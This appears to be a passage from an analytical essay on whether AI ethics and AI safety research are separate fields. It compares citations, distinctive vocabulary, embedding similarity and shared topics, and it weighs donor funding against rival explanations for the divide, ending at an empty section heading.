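Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many safety papers deal with harm to people, the usual subject of ethics research. They used a language model to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences and identified 2,182 as safety research, using a narrower definition than Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's. Only 11.3% of those abstracts mention any harm that AI causes to people or social groups, and only 8.8% use ethics vocabulary. A second model agreed with the first fairly well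 on whether an abstract mentions such harm (kappa 0.70), though this check would miss errors that both models make. If so few safety papers are about harm to people, it is unsurprising that 60% of the papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's corpus never refer to ethics, and the 40% that do may even be more than the papers' subjects would lead one to expect.

Silva and Oduro, however, see this narrow choice of subjects as the problem. They argue that safety researchers have defined harm in a way that leaves out harm to Black communities, and none of the 2,182 abstracts names such a community. Citation counts cannot settle that dispute, because a safety paper may cite everything relevant to its question while critics still argue that its authors should have asked a different one.

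Some missing citations are easier to judge than others. Silva and Oduro point to papers showing that methods for detecting toxic language and removing it from models harm racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. These papers appeared as ethics research. A later safety paper that proposes a similar filter and cites none of them omits evidence about its own method. An analyst could choose a dozen such topics, ask researchers from both fields to list the earlier papers that anyone working on each topic should know, and count how often later papers from each field cite them.

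Cunningham and Greene show how to do something similar on a large scale. They grouped papers into research areas according to who cites whom. For every pair of areas, they calculated the probability that a paper in one cites a paper in the other, then used a regression to predict that probability from the similarity of the areas' texts and the similarity of their citation links to the rest of the network. They call a pair a "knowledge gap" if there are far fewer citations between them than predicted. One gap was between two groups that both study computer vision for medical images and were developing in parallel with little contact.

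Three changes would make the method more suitable for ethics and safety. The analyst should take the two groups from existing labels, because groups formed from citations will have few citations between them by construction. The prediction should use only the similarity of the texts. If ethics and safety researchers also have different sources and readers, including the similarity of their citation links would lower the prediction and hide part of the separation. The corrected ratio from the start of this section would be a better outcome to predict than the probability of citing a particular paper, which falls as a field grows because reference lists do not grow in proportion.

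### Citations between AI and the social sciences

Safety researchers might also cite ethics papers rarely because AI researchers in general cite little outside computer science. Much of AI ethics draws on sociology, law and philosophy, so studies of citations between AI and those disciplines help show what citation rates are normal.

Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, traced AI's references from 1950 onwards. Early AI researchers cited philosophy, geography and art heavily, while modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. Wahle and colleagues found a similar change in natural language processing. The share of its citations going to computer science rose from 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020, and over the whole study period only 2.6% went to psychology and 1.0% to sociology. Their diversity index, the chance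 that two randomly chosen citations go to different fields, fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022.

According to *When AI Meets Science* (2026), papers in other disciplines that use AI are more likely to cite computer science than papers that don't, but in most fields the two groups are about equally likely to cite other outside disciplines. Adopting AI therefore seems to add references to computer science without displacing references to other fields. Computer scientists are also increasingly studying social questions on their own. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) finds that the share of AI papers with a societal research question that came from teams including social scientists or humanists fell from 28.5% to 5.8% between 2014 and 2024. It does not show whether computer scientists working alone on such questions still cite social scientists.

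These habits may affect both sides of the comparison, because many of the ethics papers in Roytburg and Miller's corpus come from language-processing venues. An analyst could check whether safety researchers' citation habits are common across computer science by adding a control group of machine-learning papers on neither ethics nor safety. If the control papers cite FAccT and AIES as rarely as safety papers on equally related subjects do, safety researchers are behaving like other computer scientists. If safety papers cite the two conferences less than the control papers do, that would be evidence of a gap specific to ethics and safety.

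## Comparing vocabulary and topics

Two researchers who have never written together or cited each other may still be working on the same problem. To look for this kind of overlap, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used the titles and abstracts in their dataset to compare the fields' words one at a time, compare whole abstracts by meaning, and read the abstracts and sort them by topic. They found that the two fields use very different vocabularies but overlap considerably in topics. They also found a gradual convergence, which is harder to interpret.

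### Ranking words by field

Simple rankings of distinctive words give too much weight to either very common words or obscure ones. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) compared how Democrats and Republicans spoke about abortion in the US Senate in 1999 and 2000. When they subtracted one party's rate of using each word from the other's, very common words such as "to" and "the" ranked highest. When they divided the rates instead, the top words were obscure ones such as "bankruptcy". "Bankruptcy" was relevant because a Democrat had proposed an amendment to stop clinic protesters from escaping fines by declaring bankruptcy, but it is a poor summary of the disagreement.

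Their solution starts from the log-odds ratio. The odds of a word are its number of uses divided by the uses of all other words, and the log-odds ratio compares those odds in two corpora:

δ = ln[(y₁ + α) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − α)] − ln[(y₂ + α) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − α)]

Here y is the number of times the word appears in a corpus, n is the total number of words in that corpus, and the subscripts refer to the two corpora. The α comes from a Dirichlet prior, an assumption about word frequencies that the analyst makes before looking at the data. In effect, the prior adds α imaginary uses of the word to each corpus, and A is the sum of α over the whole vocabulary. Without the prior, any word that one field never uses would have an infinite ratio and rank first.

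Suppose an ethics corpus and a safety corpus each contain 200,000 words, and the analyst sets α to 0.5 for every word. "Recourse", meaning a way to challenge a decision, appears 100 times in the ethics papers and 7 times in the safety papers. "Kiosk" appears 7 times in the ethics papers and never in the safety papers.

| Invented example | "recourse" | "kiosk" |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in ethics papers | 100 | 7 |
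| Uses in safety papers | 7 | 0 |
| Log-odds ratio without the prior | 2.66 | infinite |
| Log-odds ratio with the prior | 2.60 | 2.71 |
| Standard error | 0.38 | 1.46 |
| z-score | 6.9 | 1.9 |

The corpora are the same size, so the denominators almost cancel. The ratio for "recourse" is then about 100.5 / 7.5 = 13.4 (logarithm 2.60), and the ratio for "kiosk" is 7.5 / 0.5 = 15 (logarithm 2.71). The prior makes the ratio for "kiosk" finite, but the rare word still ranks first. A small prior cannot solve this problem alone, because estimates for rare words vary so much by chance.

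Monroe and colleagues therefore divide each log-odds ratio by its standard error, approximately √(1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(y₂ + α)). The resulting z-score is high only when a word is distinctive and common enough for the difference to be reliable. "Recourse" now ranks far above "kiosk", which is below the conventional threshold of 1.96. Setting a minimum number of uses would work less well, because words that barely met the minimum would tend to rank highest.

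Some very common words still rank too high after this step. An informative prior addresses this by adding imaginary uses of each word in proportion to its frequency in general text, so that a slight difference in the use of "the" counts for little. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used z-scores with an uninformative prior and deleted common function words beforehand. Monroe and colleagues advise against such deletions, which would have removed "her", an important word in the speeches about abortion they studied. Lists of function words also usually include "who" and "their", which could help show which field writes more about people.

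The z-score also treats every use of a word as independent, although authors repeat words. If all seven uses of "kiosk" come from one paper, they are closer to one observation than to seven. Suppose "recourse" appears in 40 ethics papers and 4 safety papers, out of about 1,780 in each field. Counting papers instead of uses would lower the z-score to about 4.5 for "recourse" and 0.7 for "kiosk". Paper counts are therefore a better basis for claims about what a field discusses.

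### The words that distinguish the fields

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh first list frequent words that are nearly exclusive to one field. The ethics words concern disparity, injustice, recourse, facial recognition and participatory methods, in which the people a system affects help design it. The safety words include "catastrophic", "out-of-distribution" (unlike a system's training data) and "backdoor" (a hidden trigger an attacker plants in a model). They also include terms for particular techniques, such as sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into simpler features.

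The log-odds ranking, which uses words that both fields share to some extent, gives a similar picture. Ethics papers favour words about algorithmic bias, fairness and harm to people, while safety papers favour words about reinforcement learning, adversarial attacks and robustness. Silva and Oduro found much the same contrast in papers they had collected differently. Safety papers mostly describe problems by naming what a model does, with words such as "attacks", "outputs" and "jailbreak", while ethics papers name who or what is affected, with words such as "groups" and "social". Silva and Oduro also found that 37% of safety abstracts frame no harm.

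Part of this contrast is between disciplines. Reinforcement learning and self-supervised learning (training on unlabelled data) are general machine-learning methods, so they would distinguish almost any set of engineering papers from the proceedings of a conference open to lawyers and sociologists. Comparing papers from the same conferences would remove much of that difference. Many papers are available for this comparison, since 65.8% of Silva and Oduro's ethics papers and 97.1% of their safety papers appeared at machine-learning and language-processing conferences.

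A distinctive word may also describe very little of a field's work. "Catastrophic" separates safety from ethics because ethics papers hardly use it, but few safety papers at these conferences deal directly with the risks people associate with it. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro identified, only 28 (1.3%) were mainly about AI control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72%.

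### When the selection rule supplies the words

Labelling papers by keyword makes the two groups differ in those keywords, even if the two fields have the same interests. Roytburg and Miller labelled papers this way, so a ranking of distinctive words in their data would put "interpretability" and the other safety keywords near the top of the safety list.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh avoided this problem for ethics papers by taking whole conference proceedings, but it affects part of their safety set. More than a fifth of the safety papers came from their earlier keyword search, which included words beginning with "robust", so "robustness" distinguishes safety papers from ethics papers, as expected. Repeating the ranking without the papers from that search would show how much the search contributed to the result.

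Using a language model to select papers does not remove the problem. Silva and Oduro told their model to classify research on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper studied it mainly as a frontier-safety problem, so "bias" was bound to look like an ethics word. They acknowledge this and base their argument on measures that do not depend on a paper's label, such as where race-focused papers appear, rather than on the classification of race research as ethics.

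Analysts who must use keywords can delete them from the abstracts and rank the remaining words. This helps only partly, because it leaves related words in place. An abstract will probably still mention demographic groups after "fairness" is deleted.

### Comparing whole abstracts

Word counts treat "car" and "automobile" as unrelated. Embeddings are meant to avoid that. A language model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Analysts usually compare two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

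cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In two dimensions, the vectors (4, 3) and (3, 4) have a similarity of 24 / 25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but the calculation is the same.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh embedded every title and abstract with SentenceBERT, a widely used embedding model. For each year, they averaged the similarity across all pairs of one ethics paper and one safety paper. They also compared each year's safety papers with the average embedding of all ethics papers, and each year's ethics papers with the average embedding of all safety papers. The fields grew more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers moved towards the ethics average. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chart this trend but don't quantify it.

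They warn that the recent part of the rise in similarity may have little to do with ideas. Researchers increasingly write with AI tools, which may be making scientific prose more uniform, and an embedding model could rate papers in the same style as more similar. Any increase before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would need a different explanation, so it is useful to check first when the rise occurred.

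Another explanation is that both fields began to study the same technology. An ethics paper about stereotypes in chatbots and a safety paper about jailbreaking them both describe large language models, prompts and outputs. Their abstracts will resemble each other more than those of a 2018 ethics paper on criminal sentencing and a 2018 safety paper on robot navigation. The change in subject matter is real, but it doesn't mean that researchers in the two fields have come to share any concerns.

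Control corpora can separate these explanations. Papers from an unrelated science such as chemistry would show the effect of writing tools. Machine-learning papers on neither ethics nor safety would also show the effect of AI's general turn towards language models. In Silva and Oduro's first screening, the model assigned 60,916 papers to neither field. These could serve as the second control once the analyst removes papers on reliability and explanation. The figures below are invented.

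| Average similarity | 2018 | 2025 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and safety papers | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Both fields and other machine-learning papers | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Both fields and chemistry papers | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

In this example, the similarity between ethics and safety papers rose by 0.10. The comparison with chemistry also shows 0.03 of this increase, which could come from writing style. Another 0.04 appears in the comparison with other machine-learning papers and could come from the shift to language models. Only the remaining 0.03 is specific to ethics and safety.

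The average can also rise without the fields moving towards each other. If every vector has length 1, the average similarity of all cross-field pairs equals the dot product of the two fields' mean vectors. A field's mean vector becomes longer as its papers become more alike, because their vectors cancel less when averaged. The cross-field average would therefore rise if safety researchers turned to a few popular topics, even if those topics were no closer to ethics. Using the cosine of the angle between the two mean vectors removes the effect of their lengths.

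Safety might also appear to move towards ethics because the mix of papers in the safety corpus changed. The corpus includes both older engineering work, such as a 2011 paper on robots that learn by trial and error, and recent papers from AI companies. If engineering papers make up less of the corpus each year, safety will seem to approach ethics even if no researcher's interests have changed. Repeating the calculation for a single laboratory, or for authors who published throughout the period, would test this.

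### Topics that both fields study

To compare topics directly, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed 60 risks and 79 remedies for ethics, and 56 risks and 70 remedies for safety. One of them then read every title and abstract in random order and assigned each paper up to three categories, first from its own field's list and then from both lists. They took a category from the other field's list as a sign of overlap.

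Bias in automated decisions was by far the largest ethics category, applied 843 times. Safety papers were more spread out, and their common categories included poor modelling choices (282) and unfamiliar inputs (140). Algorithmic management at work and the lack of recourse appeared almost entirely in ethics papers, while AI systems that improve themselves or collude with each other appeared almost entirely in safety papers.

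They also found substantial common ground, which they call underappreciated. The table gives their main examples, with each field's typical concern written as a question.

| Shared topic | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Can people affected by a decision understand the explanation and act on it? | Can engineers understand, monitor and control the model? |
| Benchmarks | Do tests show whether a system treats people fairly? | Do tests show whether a system is robust, open to misuse or out of control? |
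| Governance | Who is liable when a system causes harm? | Is the system reliable from development through to use? |
| Data transparency | Where did the data come from, and does it include copyrighted or abusive material? | How do the data affect what a model can do, memorize and generalize? |
| Human values | What do different people value, and how should a system represent that? | How can a system learn people's preferences from their behaviour or feedback? |

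They thought human values were perhaps the most striking overlap among the remedies. Interpretability is the clearest case of shared methods. Researchers in both fields use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that influenced a decision, and counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed it. Both also use autoencoders, which ethics researchers use to find bias inside a model and safety researchers use to find the concepts it has learned.

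The size of the overlap depends on how an analyst draws the categories. Broad categories such as "governance" group papers that have little in common and that narrower categories would separate. The two lists also contain near-duplicates: "unreliability of AI benchmarks" is an ethics risk and "benchmark inflation and reproduction crises" is a safety risk. A safety paper about bad benchmarks could therefore count as overlap because the annotator chose the ethics wording. Merging the duplicates and having a second person code a sample would make the result more reliable.

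Interpretability looks far less like common ground in Silva and Oduro's classification. It was the main topic of 761 safety papers (34.9%), whereas explanations for affected people were the main topic of only 31 of 4,226 ethics papers (0.7%). But Silva and Oduro put research on explaining narrow or deployed models in a separate class with reliability, outside both fields. That class may include much of the overlap that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found.

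### One word, several problems

The table of shared topics also shows why a shared word is weak evidence of a shared problem. "Transparency" can mean disclosing where a model's training data came from, giving a rejected applicant reasons, or tracing a calculation through a neural network. A company could do any one of these without the others. "Alignment" is even less reliable, because the fields use it differently and, as Silva and Oduro note, it can also refer to image registration, which means matching up two pictures. "Bias" can be a social injustice or a statistical error.

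Comparing vocabulary can also miss a shared problem when the two fields use different words for it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields study how people and AI systems work together, but that safety researchers often describe this as a multi-agent system in which some agents are human. In a word count, that work would appear unrelated to ethics research on human–computer interaction.

Embeddings account for context and should make fewer of these mistakes, but they can still place two papers close together because both discuss transparency in language models, even if the papers address different problems. To check directly, an analyst can take 100 abstracts from each field that use an ambiguous word, hide their sources, and have two readers record which problem each abstract addresses. If the readers mostly assign the two fields' abstracts to different problems, the analyst should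 treat the word as two separate terms.

### Technical overlap without discussion

Researchers do not always engage with the other field on the topics the two fields share. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh combined topics with the engagement scores described earlier, they found that papers engaging with the other field tended to address values and governance. None of the 59 bridging papers addressed adversarial robustness, compared with 20.19% of disengaged papers. At that rate, about 12 of the 59 would have addressed it, and the probability that none would is below one in 100,000.

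The scoring rules produce some of this difference because they credit papers for discussing the other field's positions, which is natural in an essay on governance but unusual in a paper about a new defence against attacks. Under the scoring model's instructions, a technical paper also does not count as integrating the fields merely because it combines a fairness metric with a robustness technique.

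Such papers do exist, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh applied the category "fairness under distribution shift" 78 times among the ethics remedies. This research asks whether a system that treats groups equally in testing still does so when the population changes, which is a question of both robustness and fairness. Researchers can use methods from both literatures to study it without mentioning a divide. The absence of robustness from the bridging papers therefore shows that the fields mostly discuss values and governance with each other and leave some of their technical overlap undiscussed.

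### Whether words and co-authorship agree

Vocabulary and co-authorship both indicate that the fields are distinct, but the texts suggest a less complete separation than co-authorship does. Roytburg and Miller found that most collaborations stay within one field, and the lists of distinctive words also differ sharply between the fields. Researchers in the two fields rarely write together, but they study several of the same topics, sometimes with the same methods, and their abstracts have become more alike.

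The two results are compatible, since separate groups can work on similar problems. They also come from different corpora, and their measures, 83.1% homophily and a rise in cosine similarity, share no common scale.

Topic similarity and co-authorship could be compared by measuring both in one corpus. Roytburg and Miller already have the author lists and abstracts for their 6,442 papers. An analyst could embed the abstracts, group pairs of papers by similarity, and calculate how many pairs in each group share an author. Suppose that among pairs with a similarity of 0.6 to 0.7, 1% of those within a field share an author but only 0.3% of those across fields do. Differences in topic could not easily explain that gap, so it would be evidence of a social barrier. If the two percentages were about equal, the separation in co-authorship would look like ordinary specialization, with researchers in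 both fields writing more papers on the subjects they know.

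## What the funding explanation predicts and what existing data can say

If safety and ethics researchers seldom write together, the reason may be their donors, or it may be their training, research subjects, employers or opinions of each other. These explanations differ mainly in what they predict about when the fields moved apart and which researchers have the least contact with the other side. Existing data can test few of these predictions, but they rule out the simplest account of the donors' role.

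### The causal chain

According to the funding explanation, donors pay for work on one agenda, the recipients gather in their own institutions, and they then write fewer joint papers and cite less ethics research than they would have without the money.

Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, reported a blunt account of the first two steps from Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society. Metcalf described a recruitment effort that uses money to funnel scientists and policy specialists into one ideology and hides other paths from them. He said that non-profits connected with effective altruism and longtermism (the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority) spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships.

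Any of the steps could happen without the next. In the same conversation, Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the safety community, discussed the FTX Future Fund, a grant-making body financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Some of its grants bought computer science professors out of a semester's teaching so they could do research, and the professors thought of the money as just a grant. Presumably they kept their offices, students and colleagues. In these cases, donors paid for safety research without creating a separate institution.

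The claim that funding "caused" the separation can also mean either that funding lowered the share of safety researchers who write with ethics researchers or that it reduced contact between the fields. Suppose 20 of a field's 100 safety researchers write with ethics researchers, and donors then fund 300 newcomers, 15 of whom do the same. The share with an ethics co-author falls from 20% to about 9% (35 of 400), even though nobody has stopped collaborating and the number who collaborate has risen. Whether the donors reduced contact between the fields depends on what the newcomers would otherwise have done. Ethics researchers lost potential co-authors if the newcomers would have studied fairness, but lost nothing if they would have gone into banking.

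### Rival explanations

An alternative to the funding explanation is that the two fields recruit from different disciplines. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that both are interdisciplinary but draw on different disciplines in different proportions. They ask whether some of the tension comes from these disciplinary differences more than from disagreement about values. The same differences could explain the separation in co-authorship, since lawyers and mathematicians, for example, seldom write together regardless of who funds them.

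The fields may also have different problems and standards of evidence. Roytburg and Miller describe a complaint from the engineering side that ethics researchers' calls for justice are too hard to formalize and build into a system. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the safety field, cites Ahmed's research for the observation that safety researchers rely heavily on trust and reputation. Outsiders who don't know these researchers have less reason to build on their results.

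Personal and political hostility could keep people apart even when they share a subject. Its effect is hard to separate from that of funding, because money is one of the main grievances. Roytburg and Miller report the charge that speculative risks divert talent, funding and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Hostility may also affect where critics publish. Metcalf and Jenna Burrell, who edited a special journal issue on AI and power, told Hendrix that several of its papers had been hard to get published, partly because earlier reviewers thought they were too negative about the computing community. Conference data would miss papers published in such a journal.

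Employment in industry could also explain the separation. Transformer points out that less than a decade ago, a university laboratory could afford the few processors needed to train a language model. Companies now control access to the largest models, and people who join a company tend to write with their new colleagues. This would separate safety researchers at companies from ethics researchers at universities even without philanthropic funding.

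Finally, donors may have chosen people who were already separate. Ahmed recalled noticing, as a graduate student at Berkeley, that people interested in these ideas were "a tightly clustered community", well before Bankman-Fried's money arrived in 2022. Other donors were already active when Ahmed noticed this, so the recollection doesn't show that the cluster formed without money. But it does show why comparing funded and unfunded researchers could be misleading. Suppose 5% of grant recipients' papers have an ethics co-author, compared with 15% for other safety researchers. If the figures were also 5% and 15% before the first grant, the grants didn't create the gap, even though the comparison would suggest they did.

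### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | When contact between the fields falls | Donor-funded and unfunded safety researchers | Researchers whom companies pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors' funding | After grants begin, most where they are largest | Funded researchers lose contact, while similar unfunded ones do not | Little change, unless they came through donor-funded programmes |
| Different disciplines | Contact is low before the grants and changes slowly | No difference between people with the same training | No difference between people with the same training |
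| Different problems and standards of evidence | When researchers change subject or method | No difference between people working on the same problem in the same way | No difference between people working on the same problem in the same way |
| Hostility | After public quarrels, such as the one over the March 2023 letter | Least contact among people who identify strongly with a side, funded or not | Least contact at companies that the other side criticizes most |
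| Industry employment | When researchers join companies | No difference among those at universities | Less contact than university researchers, in both fields |
| Donors' choice of recipients | No fall when grants begin | Funded researchers have less contact, but already did before their grants | No prediction |

The funding and selection explanations predict the same thing about funded researchers once their grants have begun, so distinguishing them requires records from before the grants. Both could also be true. A donor might pick someone who already works mostly with other safety researchers and then pay for a post at an institute where the only colleagues are safety researchers.

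Comparing grant recipients with "unfunded" researchers also needs care, because researchers without a philanthropic grant usually have other funding. Both safety and ethics researchers may have a salary from Google, for example. If the comparison group were mostly company employees, the results would mix the effects of philanthropic and corporate funding.

### When the money and the venues arrived

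Conference documents give a partial timeline. ACM SIGAI's *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2017) announced the AIES conference. The conference's *Program Guide* (2018) and the programme of AIES (2019) name its early sponsors, and *Sponsors* names those of We Robot, a conference on robotics law and policy. Columbia University's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy*, a list of resources, shows which programmes and fairness meetings existed by about 2018. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) describes where safety researchers met a few years later.

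| Date | Venue or funding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2017 | Fairness researchers hold meetings before FAT* begins | Columbia University |
| September 2017 | The call for papers for AIES names both value alignment and data bias | ACM SIGAI |
| February 2018 | First AIES. Sponsors: Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, Future of Life Institute, DeepMind Ethics & Society, IBM Research AI, PricewaterhouseCoopers and Tulane University. FAT* also holds its first conference | AIES |
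| About 2018 | Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has a project on risks from advanced AI. The AI Now institute and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative work on AI and society | Columbia University |
| January 2019 | Second AIES. Both existential-risk organisations sponsor it again, and the US National Science Foundation, Google, Facebook, Amazon and the Partnership on AI join them | AIES |
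| 2019 | Microsoft, Google X, Intel and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative sponsor We Robot | We Robot |
| 2021 | Safety has no independent conference, but workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI are a regular fixture | *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* |
| 2022 | The FTX Future Fund makes large grants, then dissolves after FTX goes bankrupt | *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* |

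These records show that existential-risk organisations were paying for AI research events by early 2018, and that companies and a public agency were supporting meetings where fairness researchers presented. The records do not give amounts or show when each funder started, and some of the money must have arrived before the recorded dates. A complete funding explanation has to include the companies and the public agency. If separate institutes can isolate safety researchers, separate fairness conferences with corporate sponsors could isolate ethics researchers in the same way.

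The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports research on existential risk, and the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, both helped pay for the first AIES, now one of the two main ethics conferences. Their sponsorship is evidence against the simplest version of the funding explanation, in which existential-risk donors paid only for a separate research community. According to AIES's *Sponsors*, the money supported PhD students, invited speakers and social events, and reduced the registration fee. The organisers gave 20 of 65 student applicants free registration and a travel grant. One of the 20 presented a poster titled "Justice Beyond Utility in Artificial Intelligence".

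The programme mixed the fields as well. It opened with a public panel on superhuman intelligence. The next morning, a session on value alignment included a paper on incorrigibility, a machine's resistance to correction by its operators. A session on bias and fairness followed immediately, with the same chair. The alignment papers had 13 authors and the fairness papers had 15, with no overlap. The two sessions' eight papers are too few to support a conclusion about the fields, but they illustrate that researchers can present in the same room, under the same chair and sponsor, without co-authoring papers.

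This evidence doesn't rule out a more careful version of the claim, that donors may have given small sums to shared events and far larger ones to separate institutes. Testing that would require the size of each grant. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's data label papers by venue, so any safety paper that existential-risk organisations helped bring to AIES appears as ethics.

### Existing studies against the predictions

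Roytburg and Miller write that their network analysis reveals a divide sustained by "separate conferences, funding streams, and academic departments". Their data include the conference where each paper appeared but nothing about grants or departments, so the analysis cannot reveal anything about either. Their corpus also starts in 2020, at least two years after existential-risk organisations began sponsoring AIES, which leaves no earlier period for comparison. They could have looked for changes after the Future Fund's grants in 2022 or the open letter in 2023, but they pooled all the years when they measured homophily. (They paid for the study themselves, so at least no donor had a stake in the answer.)

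Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are more cautious. They place private funding, lobbying and geopolitical interests outside their scope, but allow that these may be the main drivers of radical confrontation. They leave open how far particular funding sources encourage confrontation over bridging. They also suggest that staying out of the quarrel may protect an institution's funding from political polarization. If so, researchers would avoid the other field for fear of losing funding, even if no donor had asked them to.

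Their results offer some support for the explanation that the fields are separate because they study different problems. Reward modelling, training a system to predict what people prefer, is a topic in 25% of their bridging papers and 38% of their confrontational ones, but only 10% of disengaged papers. Both friendly and hostile contact seem to occur where the fields' subjects overlap. This doesn't rule out funding as a cause, since donors influence which subjects people study.

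The acknowledgements in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's paper are an example of the funding data available. Kasirzadeh had a grant from AI2050, a programme of the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and an affiliation with Google DeepMind, while Gyevnár had university and British public funding. One paper cannot show how philanthropic, corporate or public support affects research, but a dataset of thousands of such statements could.

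Figures from earlier sections can be used to set a rough upper limit on the direct effect of funding. The LessWrong survey of machine-learning conferences linked about 600 of its 2,300 safety papers (26%) to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In Roytburg and Miller's network, 15% of safety authors' collaborations are with ethics authors, compared with 45% if people paired at random, which leaves a gap of 30 percentage points to explain.

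Suppose donor-funded researchers account for 26% of safety authors' collaborations. Funding would have its largest possible role if they never worked with ethics researchers. In that case, the ethics share of the remaining collaborations would be 15% / 0.74, or about 20%.

| Invented case: without the money, funded researchers would | Ethics share of all safety authors' collaborations | Part of the 30-point gap that funding explains |
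|---|---|---|
| Collaborate like unfunded safety researchers | 20% | about one-sixth |
| Choose collaborators at random from both fields | 27% | about two-fifths |

The second case is generous, because hardly any researcher in any field chooses collaborators at random. But the inputs are rough, because the survey covers different conferences and years, counts papers instead of collaborations, and would miss a grant that doesn't show up in an author's affiliation. The calculation also leaves out indirect effects. For example, a donor-funded fellowship might make a topic popular, and students with no connection to the donor might then take it up and write only with each other. If funding explains most of the separation, it must have worked largely through such indirect effects or through grants the survey missed.

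### How the safety community formed

The closest study of the chain's first two steps is qualitative. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues asked how social, intellectual and organisational practices develop and maintain the safety community. They examined the community's research papers as well as the forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions mentioned earlier. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one community.

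This is good evidence that people built the field deliberately and that donors paid for some of that work. Ahmed and colleagues report that many of the Future Fund's grants strengthened the community and extended its influence on how outsiders think about AI. It is weaker evidence that the community depends on any one donor. Ahmed and colleagues trace the community's origins to the early 2000s and found it "still going strong" after the Future Fund dissolved. Ahmed told Hendrix that the team had wondered in 2022 whether the community might be gone within a year, and that the opposite happened. Because other donors remained, its survival does not show that it could do without donors.

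Some of what the study describes fits the rival explanations better. It opens with an imagined undergraduate who joins a student group, reads about superintelligence, follows online debates and then takes a job building language models at a technology company. The student forms convictions and friendships before earning a salary, and the salary comes from industry. Donors may have paid for the student group or the forum, but the story doesn't mention them. Ahmed and colleagues also stress that the community's members are spread across companies, universities and policy organisations, so the field is not confined to its own institutes. If members have little contact with ethics researchers at the same university, shared forums and loyalties are a more likely reason than working in a separate institute.

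The study cannot test the chain's last step. Ahmed and colleagues did not set out to compare funded with unfunded researchers or count joint papers, and they chose not to examine AI ethics in depth. Because they selected the safety community for its shared culture, they could not learn how common such a culture is in other young fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say equivalent research on AI ethics is largely lacking.

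Some safety researchers agree that their field is closed. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, who commonly named being too insular as a mistake. The interviewees were not a representative sample, and insularity towards academia, policy-makers or the public is not the same as distance from AI ethics.

### Divisions within AI ethics

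If disciplines keep researchers apart, there should be divisions within AI ethics too. *Making problems* (Moats, Holtrop and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that there are. A team of social scientists, computer scientists, philosophers and specialists in research metrics tried to map AI ethics and wrote about the disagreements they had while doing it.

They began in 2020 by searching for papers from 2000 to 2019 with "artificial intelligence" and a word beginning "ethic" in the title or abstract, and were surprised to find only 1,287. They then scored lists of AI terms and ethics terms from 1 to 5, and kept the 5,455 papers that scored at least 5 on both lists. The ethics list gave "risk" 3 points and "safety" and "security" 1 each, so a safety paper that used all three words would have met the ethics threshold.

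Moats tried to map the papers but could not find distinct clusters. A colleague, van Eck, used different software to map the 1,000 most relevant papers, linking two papers if one cited the other, if they shared references, or if later papers cited both. This map suggested fairly clear divisions between disciplines. The two maps don't contradict each other, because they used different kinds of link, but someone who saw only one could easily have misjudged how divided the field was.

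The interviews supported van Eck's map. Many AI ethics researchers told the team that discussion often stayed within disciplines, even in collaborative projects and at FAccT. The team also held two focus groups of five to seven people, one on criminal justice and one on radiology. One participant complained that a social scientist had refused to define key terms because they wanted everyone to feel included, and felt that discussion ends there. A social scientist in the group replied that working out where the terms were unclear was part of the process.

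This exchange was about method and could have started without a donor. Similar differences could explain some of the distance between ethics and safety, where the range of disciplines is at least as wide. The evidence is thin. Moats and colleagues deliberately say little about their findings on the field, their participants were somewhat more European than they had intended, and they did not study AI safety or compare funding sources. But they show that researchers can attend the same conference, share a broad purpose and still talk mostly within their own disciplines. An estimate of how much donors separated ethics and safety has to allow for the distance that would have existed without them.

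## Designing a study that could isolate the effect of funding

To estimate how much donor funding separated the fields, an analyst needs to know who received the money and when, how much contact those people had with the other field before and after, and how that contact would have changed without the money. Nobody can observe the last of these, so the analyst has to estimate it from a comparison group. Safety researchers are the natural group to study first, because the funding explanation is mainly about them.

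### Linking grants to authors

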